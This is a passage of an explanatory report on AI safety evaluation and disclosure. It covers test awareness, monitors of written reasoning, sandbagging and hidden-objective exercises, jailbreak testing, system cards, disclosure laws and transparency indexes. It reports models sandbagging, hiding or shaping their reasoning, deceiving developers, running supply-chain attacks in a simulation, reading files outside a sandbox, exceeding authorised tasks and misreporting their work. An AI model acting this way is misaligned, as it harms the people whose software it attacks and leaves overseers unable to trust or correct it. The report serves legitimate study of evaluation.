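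Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well a model would recognize tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. This assumes that the model answers honestly. They acknowledge that no one has tested this assumption, and a model hiding its awareness would have a reason to answer incorrectly.

### Whether it says so

Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks had risen from 2% to 20.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the model's training, according to Anthropic figures cited by Li and colleagues.

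These figures are lower limits on how often models notice tests. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may notice just as many. The rates also depend on the setting. When OpenAI had Astra continue real coding tasks, Astra mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 9.6% of cases, far less often than in Apollo's staged scenarios.

### Whether its behaviour changes

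Nayan and colleagues sent an 8-billion-parameter model 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they described the task as real or hypothetical. The model outright refused 16.5% of the requests described as real and 10.7% of those described as hypothetical. Most of the difference was a rise in ambiguous answers, and the rate of clear compliance hardly changed.

In their wider experiment, with 200 harmful requests and 35 models, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. If models simply behaved well for examiners and badly otherwise, compliance should have risen when they were told the situation was real. The models that were best at spotting tests were also the least affected by framing, which is somewhat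 reassuring, though all of them were small by current standards.

A model's behavior may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it suspects a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran 55 harmful prompts 500 times each on Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model complied 57.3% of the time when its reasoning suggested that the user was testing its abilities, and 25.2% of the time when its reasoning suggested a test of its limits. This is a correlation from one model, on prompts chosen to provoke such reasoning. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences of each kind into the model's reasoning to look for a causal effect, but they describe the direction of that effect inconsistently, so the correlation is the more reliable finding.

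A single "awareness rate" can't correct a safety score, because two models may mention tests equally often while one treats the test as a puzzle to solve and the other treats it as a reason to refuse. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness or its effects across their models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant.

### Tests that are harder to recognise

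Models can pick up on details that their testers overlooked, which limits how much more realistic tests can help. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent in a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Realism also creates a safety risk, because connecting a model to the real internet is more convincing than simulating it, and agents in tests have broken into real systems.

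Developers can also build tests from real usage. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents and kept each conversation up to its last step. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol then each produced a new ending, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). These rates give some indication of how the models behave in ordinary use, because nobody chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour.

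To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed a judge model the original ending alongside Astra's and asked which was real. The judge picked Astra's 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test more often than the models in the original traffic had (9.6% against 0.76%). But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness of testing therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, although awareness that didn't appear in its reasoning might.

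This method also has limits. Li and colleagues found that replacing the last few messages of a conversation leaves the style of the model that wrote the earlier ones in place, and that this style affects how much the whole conversation looks like a test. OpenAI's staff may also use coding agents differently from its customers. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise without a company's records, and the public conversations that Li and colleagues used instead are unlikely to match any one company's traffic.

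### Reading or altering the model's internal state

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for signs of test awareness that its answers don't reveal. Nayan and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the numbers that models compute internally while reading a prompt. When they reworded the prompts, the models' answers about whether they were in a test became much less accurate, but the probes still distinguished test prompts from others with an AUROC of at least 0.98. A model can therefore have this information internally without using it when asked.

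Researchers can also change those numbers as the model runs, a technique called steering. In principle, this lets a tester suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see how its behavior changes. Nayan and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter model and changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points in either direction, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. Steering the model towards "real use" made it safer and steering it towards "test" made it riskier, the opposite of what people usually fear.

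Zhuang and Aranguri found that steering also changes the kind of awareness. When they steered Qwen3-32B towards awareness, the share of its test-related remarks that concerned only its abilities rose from 28.9% to 57.0%, and the share that concerned only its limits fell from 43.9% to 19.4%. A developer who reports suppressing a model's awareness by some percentage may therefore have left the part that affects safety largely intact. A steered model also differs slightly from the one customers will use, so good behaviour under steering isn't enough to show that the released model will behave well. Outside testers can rarely steer closed models because they don't have the weights.

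### What the written reasoning is worth

A model's written reasoning can show intentions that its actions leave unclear. If a model does badly on a task, its actions alone rarely show whether it was unable to do better or underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning generally caught more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only actions.

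OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is weaker evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra writes shorter reasoning, more often writes almost none, and more often leaves out what a monitor would need. Most of this difference disappears when Astra reasons at length, though in some tests it gives a plausible reason for its answer that is independent of what actually influenced it.

Astra can also shape its reasoning on request much more than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 can. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra to think about anything but the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer.

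This doesn't prove that Astra hides its reasoning when nobody asks it to. OpenAI found no sign that the model can solve a hard problem while hiding the necessary steps in unrelated text, so it may be able to hide its reasoning only on tasks it can do without writing anything down. But the set of such tasks is growing, and OpenAI expects that if the trend continues in later models, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

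A plan to deceive in a model's written reasoning is a serious warning, but reasoning that shows no sign of deception is weak evidence of safety if the model often writes very little.

### Planting a flaw to test the testers

Nobody has a set of frontier models known to be unsafe on which to try out a test. The nearest substitute is a blind exercise, in which one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

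In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. Three found the hidden objective, using the model's weights and training data, among other things. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. This suggests that investigators' success depends heavily on their access to the model, although four teams and one flaw are a small sample.

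AISI's December 2025 exercise tested methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged on certain tests, and a second team tried ten detection methods. The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Probes had looked promising before the exercise but were unreliable during it.

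Further training worked better, and even one correct demonstration of the task was enough to make the sandbagging models show their full ability. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a tester who only wants to measure a model's ability can use the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging.

In a newer exercise, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage or underperform in secret, withheld the instruction from automated monitors, and found that the monitors sometimes failed to catch it. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise by themselves, so none of these exercises gives a detection rate that applies to new models. They do show that some methods can miss a flaw known to be present, so a clean result from those methods should count only as weak evidence that a model has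 no flaw.

### AISI's simulation of Astra

Before Astra's release, AISI tested it in a scenario based on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. Astra had to solve a difficult hacking exercise. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated every tool and website, so Astra could not reach any real system.

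Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, getting malicious code into software that others depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

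OpenAI's test and AISI's rank the two models in opposite orders, although both measure whether a model stays within its limits when a hacking task is very hard. In OpenAI's hacking exercise with a planted target, Sol went out of bounds in more than half of the runs and Astra never did. In AISI's scenario, Astra went out of bounds more than four times as often as Sol. Neither result alone is a reliable measure of a model's restraint in general.

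The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. In earlier results included in OpenAI's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more clearly. The card was published before AISI's figure of 29.2%, so it doesn't explain why that figure is higher than 12%.

The simulation shows that Astra can choose and carry out such an attack without being asked. It also gives developers a specific failure to fix and a way to check whether the fix worked. But the 29.2% rate alone can't predict how often Astra will attack anyone. That would also require knowing how often real tasks resemble the scenario and how often the safeguards fail, since AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. If people gave Astra ten million tasks a day and one in 100,000 resembled the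 scenario, the rate would imply about 29 attempts a day before any safeguard acted, but if only one in a billion did, it would imply about one a year. Both shares are invented, and nobody has published a real one. Even if a random sample of n real tasks contained no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

AISI names Astra's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulated environment. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. A model willing to attack whatever it believes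 is simulated could therefore attack a real system by mistake.

The figures also apply only to the models tested. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) shows that by December AISI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for hacking ability. Rates across three OpenAI models ranged from zero to 29.2%, so they provide little basis for guessing the successor's rate.

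### Testing the safeguards

Tests of safeguards measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past a model's training and the filters around it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, tried 1,810 known attacks that hide instructions in text an agent reads, such as a web page. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had, on average, an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

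Such a result is best read as an estimate of the effort an attack takes. It supports the claim that attacks on Astra take more effort than attacks on Sol, for attackers who use these techniques and stop after 15 tries. The effort required can also drop suddenly. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces widely reusable jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so anyone relying on an older estimate had to test again.

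## What companies publish about safety

Few people ever watch a safety test. Most readers learn about one from the company that built the model, through one of five kinds of document:

| Document | When it appears | What a reader should be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before the models it covers, with later revisions | Which capabilities the company considers dangerous, and what it has promised to do about them |
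| System card | With each new model | Whether the tests support the decision to release that model |
| Risk report | Periodically, for all the company's models together | Whether the overall argument about risk holds up |
| Incident post | After something goes wrong | What happened, and whether the company's earlier documents gave any warning of it |
| Blog announcement | On launch day | Very little, except by comparing it with the system card |

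Readers often need several of these documents at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, presents the company's tests as an update to its August risk report, and both documents use thresholds from its safety framework. The categories also overlap. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sealed-off test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it in the system card, so anyone who read only the launch announcement could easily have missed it.

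### What developers must now publish

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

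The company must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a company can comply without covering bias or users' mental health.

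Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The public can't obtain these summaries or incident reports through records requests. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

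The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may meet these duties by following the Code or show compliance in another way, and that the European Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter commits to writing a "Model Report" before it puts a model with systemic risk on the market.

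The Model Report must contain much more than California's summaries. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires the developer to justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also include all the relevant test results, explain how it elicited the model's abilities, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The report goes to the EU's AI Office without redactions, unless national security law requires them. But the developer can send it through a secure channel, so the public may not see the fullest account of a model's risks.

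### One claim, from score to headline

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is for vetted customers. One of Anthropic's main claims is that the model does not reach a threshold called CB-2. A model would cross this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

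In one test, Anthropic gave a model a set of RNA sequences with measurements of how well each performed some unnamed function. The model had to predict the measurements for other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. It made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and a million tokens, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the results. Anthropic plots the individual runs, except those that scored below the median human. Dyno keeps the sequences private so that they don't end up in a model's training data.

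The model was compared with 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning and biology, who were told to spend at most two to three hours on the task. It scored above the group's 75th percentile on design and 90th percentile on prediction, and one of its runs beat the best human at prediction. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in that job market on this kind of task.

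The link between the test result and the CB-2 threshold is harder to follow. Anthropic set two marks of "notable capability" for the test: a mean score above the 75th percentile of the humans, and a mean score above the best human. It reports that the model passed the first. But neither mark is the CB-2 threshold, which has no numerical cutoff. Anthropic calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences, so even a perfect score would not have been enough to put the model over CB-2.

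The judgement instead depends mostly on what people found when they used the model. Experts tried to plan attacks with its help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, failed to challenge weak questions, and sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of earlier studies. Readers can see the rating scale and the individual ratings, but not the conversations they were based on.

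The card also contains some contrary evidence. In a planning exercise, five teams designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team had a biologist and a specialist in language models. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise in this scenario, although the specialists kept a modest edge. CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so this result is somewhat worrying, but five teams working on one agricultural problem can't settle the matter.

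The experts generally used an earlier version of the model that had its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses on which it based its judgement were more pronounced in that version. It sees similar weaknesses in the final model, but acknowledges that the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence. Anthropic does not mention this in its summary of findings, where it writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final version.

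Anthropic writes in the executive summary that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". This states the conclusion fairly and keeps the doubt, but it leaves out that the model matched top human performers on the RNA test and that generalists did nearly as well as specialists in the planning exercise.

Anthropic makes a different kind of claim about CB-1, a lower threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. Its tests for this threshold did have numerical marks. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with a mark of 0.80. Anthropic therefore treats the model as if it had crossed CB-1 and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low.

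Other conclusions in the card are harder to check. Anthropic concludes that the model has not doubled the pace of the company's AI research, based partly on internal measures of acceleration. It left many of those measures out of the public version of its August risk report because it considers them sensitive.

### How complete the reports are

The gaps in Anthropic's card are common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) measured how common they are by comparing the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers checked each criterion independently, and then all three met to resolve disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies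 for comment.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partially by at least one report, and 8 of those were met fully. None of the reports met the other seven. No company gave a sample question, fully described how it had elicited the model's abilities, or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Any one test usually met far fewer than 16 criteria. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its laboratory-protocol tests, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to another biology test. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

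Missing details can change what a result means. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later used a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's report didn't show.

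The companies wrote their reports before STREAM was public, and McCaslin helped create it. The comparison left out red teaming and trials with human participants, which are often a large part of the argument. But the three reports were chosen because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report was probably worse. Anthropic's 2026 card fills some of the gaps. For the RNA test, it includes the number of attempts, the time and token limits, and a description of the human group, but it still doesn't specify what result would have put the model over CB-2.

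Companies publish less about social harms than about weapons risks. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with model releases and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They found that the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

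Part of that difference in rigour may come from the team accepting blog posts and press releases from developers, but only peer-reviewed papers from its search for outside studies. More importantly, anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from or what the training cost. In interviews, developers told Reuel and colleagues that such disclosures often get low priority unless they help to sell the product or a regulation requires them.

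### What an index of disclosure measures

Researchers also combine many such checks into a single score for each company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they had disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Most companies disclosed test results, but none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data.

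The average had been 58 a year earlier, but companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers updated the indicators and made several stricter. They also added companies, and gathered the information themselves for six that did not submit a report. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost only 2 to 6 points, which stricter scoring might explain. Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37, which is harder to attribute to the new method. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

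A high score on this index means that a company has published a lot about how it builds, tests and distributes its models. Many of the points have little to do with danger, since 34 of the 100 indicators concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. On the indicators about risk, a company earns the point for publishing the result, even if the result shows that its model is dangerous.

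A high disclosure score is little evidence of safety (its likelihood ratio is close to 1) unless safer companies also tend to disclose more. They may well do so, because a company with something to hide has a reason to disclose less. But Wan and colleagues found that scores largely reflected how much effort companies put into disclosure, and that companies selling mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those selling to consumers. IBM's score of 95 therefore shows that IBM's customers can check more of its claims than xAI's customers can, but not that IBM's models are safer.

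The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to measure safety practices as well as disclosure. Seven experts graded nine companies in July, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index's reviewers also found that four companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause development, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

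The index has separate grades for information sharing and for "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling much more powerful systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic had the highest grade in both, with a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. The information-sharing grade is therefore a poor measure of how safe the panel judged the company to be.

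The grades are also expert opinion. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, and the panel includes outspoken critics of the industry such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. The reviewers based their grades only on public documents and the companies' survey answers, so a company that does careful work in private may get less credit than it deserves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business customers that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use.

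### Whether the results support the conclusions

A more serious criticism is that even a fully detailed company report might not justify its conclusions. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons, but could not yet do so. Yet o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI published with it. OpenAI did not explain why such results meant that o3 was still below the threshold, or what score would have put it above. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently help with the hardest steps, but the figures it published came from six multiple-choice tests.

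Critics also doubt that companies try hard enough to get the best performance from their models in tests. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for an older Claude model and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already obtained 0.51 with the older model. The testers' methods had affected the score far more than the change of model, but people who read only Anthropic's report could not have known this.

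The criticism that the companies left out a step in the argument is correct. Reed and colleagues found independently that none of the three reports specified what would have disproved its conclusion. The conclusions may still have been true. A company could reasonably have argued that high scores on written tests overstate the danger, as the trial by Hong and colleagues later suggested. But it would have needed to make that argument, and preferably to say beforehand what evidence would change its conclusion.

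Anthropic's recent cards do contain an argument, and critics now question whether its method can keep working. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with releasing that model but thought the company's process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for later models. The card for Mythos 5.1 partly supports this worry. Anthropic no longer runs its automated tests of AI research ability on new models, because recent models have passed the highest human scores on many of the tests. Its judgement now depends most on its staff's experience of working with the model, which outsiders can't examine.

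### Why companies hold back

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this. An attacker could learn from a detailed biology test which steps are hardest, and test questions lose their value once they leak into training data. Reed and colleagues accept both points but think companies can usually work around them. A company can publish a single sample question with the dangerous parts removed, or have an outside body confirm that the hidden details are sound. STREAM gives credit for such confirmation. Under the EU's Code, officials read material that is withheld from the public.

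The need to keep information from attackers doesn't explain all the gaps. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of times a company ran a test, or from the score that would have led it to delay a release. Commercial confidentiality is a stronger justification for withholding some items, such as how much AI is speeding up a company's own research. Rivals would like to know this, but it is also one of the things the public has most reason to want to know.

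Developers can also fairly complain that publishing anything exposes them to criticism that silent rivals escape. Reed and colleagues could examine OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind only because those companies had published enough. Some others had released no report for their main models, or too little to compare. Companies that disclose details may also have to correct them publicly, which a company that disclosed nothing would avoid. In a changelog to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic admitted that it had wrongly described its training data for a puzzle benchmark. It had trained on the public test questions as well as the public training questions, although the scores it reported came from a separate set.

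Indexes partly offset this by giving low marks for silence. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* singles out xAI and Midjourney for sharing no information about their models' risks or how they reduce them. But low marks seem to give companies little incentive to do more than the minimum. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from being near the top. SB 53 reduces the advantage of silence by making every large frontier developer publish something, but it requires only summaries, so a company can comply with far less detail than Anthropic's card contains.

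## When a company's statement is credible

Even a complete safety report comes from a company that wants people to use its product. A reader who can't check the report has to decide how much to believe it, a kind of problem economists have studied since the 1970s. The answer depends largely on what the company had to give up to make the statement and what it would lose if the statement turned out to be false.

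### Talk, costly acts and silence

In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI, left the company. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that they weren't sure when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that it was fine if this caused delays. The leaders of a careless company could have written the same thing, because it required no sacrifice and nobody could check it.

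Economists call a statement cheap talk if the listener can't check it and the speaker faces no penalty for lying. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. As their interests diverge, the speaker can credibly convey only vaguer information, and eventually none. If a developer warns customers not to rely on its model for drug doses, the customers can probably believe it, because a dosing error would hurt both them and the developer. But a developer would like people to think its model is safe whether or not it is, so it's about as likely to call an unsafe model safe as a safe one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

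A company's actions can be more convincing than its statements. Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can pick out able applicants when they can't observe ability. A degree can help even if it teaches nothing useful for the job, as long as less able people find it harder to get one. In general, an action is a credible signal of a quality if it is harder or more expensive for those who lack that quality. Suppose a developer could win $50 million in extra sales by promising to pay for any damage its model causes. If it expects $10 million in claims from a safe model and $200 million from an unsafe one, it will make the promise only when it thinks the model is safe. A $10 million donation to safety research is a weaker signal, because it costs a careless developer as much as a careful one and may earn both the same good publicity.

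Silence can be informative too, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981. Suppose firms can prove how safe their products are and can't lie about it. The safest firm publishes its results. Buyers then lower their estimate of the silent firms' average safety, so the next safest firm publishes as well, and this continues until only the least safe firm has no reason to publish. Ronald Dye (1985) showed that the argument fails when outsiders can't tell whether a silent firm has any results, because a firm with bad results can then pass for one that has none.

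Take 100 firms, of which 40 are unsafe. Half of the safe firms and half of the unsafe ones have test results, the tests are always right, and firms publish only good results. Thirty of the 60 safe firms publish. The other 30 have nothing to publish, and all 40 unsafe firms stay silent. A silent firm is therefore unsafe with probability 40/70, or 57%, up from 40%. The more firms have results, the worse silence looks:

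| Share of firms with results | Silent safe firms | Silent unsafe firms | Chance that a silent firm is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 40 | 43% |
| 50% | 30 | 40 | 57% |
| 90% | 6 | 40 | 87% |
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 100% |

It would help to require every firm to state whether it had test results, even if it didn't have to reveal them. Of the 70 silent firms, 20 would have to admit to having unpublished results, and all 20 would be unsafe. Each of the other 50 would still have a 40% chance of being unsafe. But the rule would also give a firm that expects bad results a reason not to run the test, so it works best if firms are also required to test.

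Leading developers have published biology and hacking tests for many models, so readers can reasonably assume that these developers have also tested a new model. On other subjects, a company may know very little. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). On a subject like this, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is hiding a bad result or never did the study.

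### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

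A company has little reason to claim falsely that its own product deceives people, so OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that the tests went badly. Its decision to shelve the model is also evidence that its tests can stop a release. If a company's tests never do, outsiders can't tell whether its models are good or its standards are low. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes this as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

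OpenAI did give something up by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, OpenAI went without its newest flagship for between a few weeks and nearly two months, while it was competing closely with Anthropic and raising money. But it still had something new to sell. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, it released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after it cancelled Astra.

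A company that cared only about money might also have held the model back. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and another public failure could have cost OpenAI more money than a few weeks of delay. Holding the model back would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's concern for safety if the fault would have harmed only outsiders.

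Outsiders also can't easily tell how strict OpenAI's standard was. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not name them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A company facing this trade-off could lower its standard slightly with each release. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same two evaluations to judge whether OpenAI had fixed the fault by November.

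Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his own examples of the company acting against its commercial interests in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. He also wrote that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors mention them to sell their own products.

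The filters are the better signal because outsiders can observe what Anthropic gives up by using them. Biologists know when a model refuses their questions, but only Anthropic can say how large its lead was in February. Neither act proves that the safeguards work. Amodei also chose his own examples, as did Calvin, whose opposing list included $500 billion in computing deals and a draft bill that would override parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's acts involved sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations left it little choice in several cases.

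### Whether alarming statements are advertising

Admitting that a model is dangerous can also help a company sell it. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking, meaning that with suitable tools and access, the model could find new security flaws and attack secure systems without human help. A security company might want to buy the model for those same abilities.

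This objection is strong when customers want more of the alarming ability. It is much weaker against the admission about GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers don't want a model that gives false reports of its own work. An admission of unreliability, deception or failed safeguards is therefore more credible than an admission of great power.

A company's warning about its model can be true even if it also advertises the model. AISI's simulation, in which Astra completed attacks on software suppliers more often than two earlier models, supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is a capable hacker. A company's actions after a warning are also evidence. If Anthropic had wanted only publicity from the dangers of Mythos, it could have issued its warnings and sold the model to everyone immediately. Going four months without general sales is an expensive way to make a product look more desirable, though limited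 access can have that effect.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A promise is more believable if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Safety promises often don't meet this condition, because a company usually has to keep them when doing so hurts it most.

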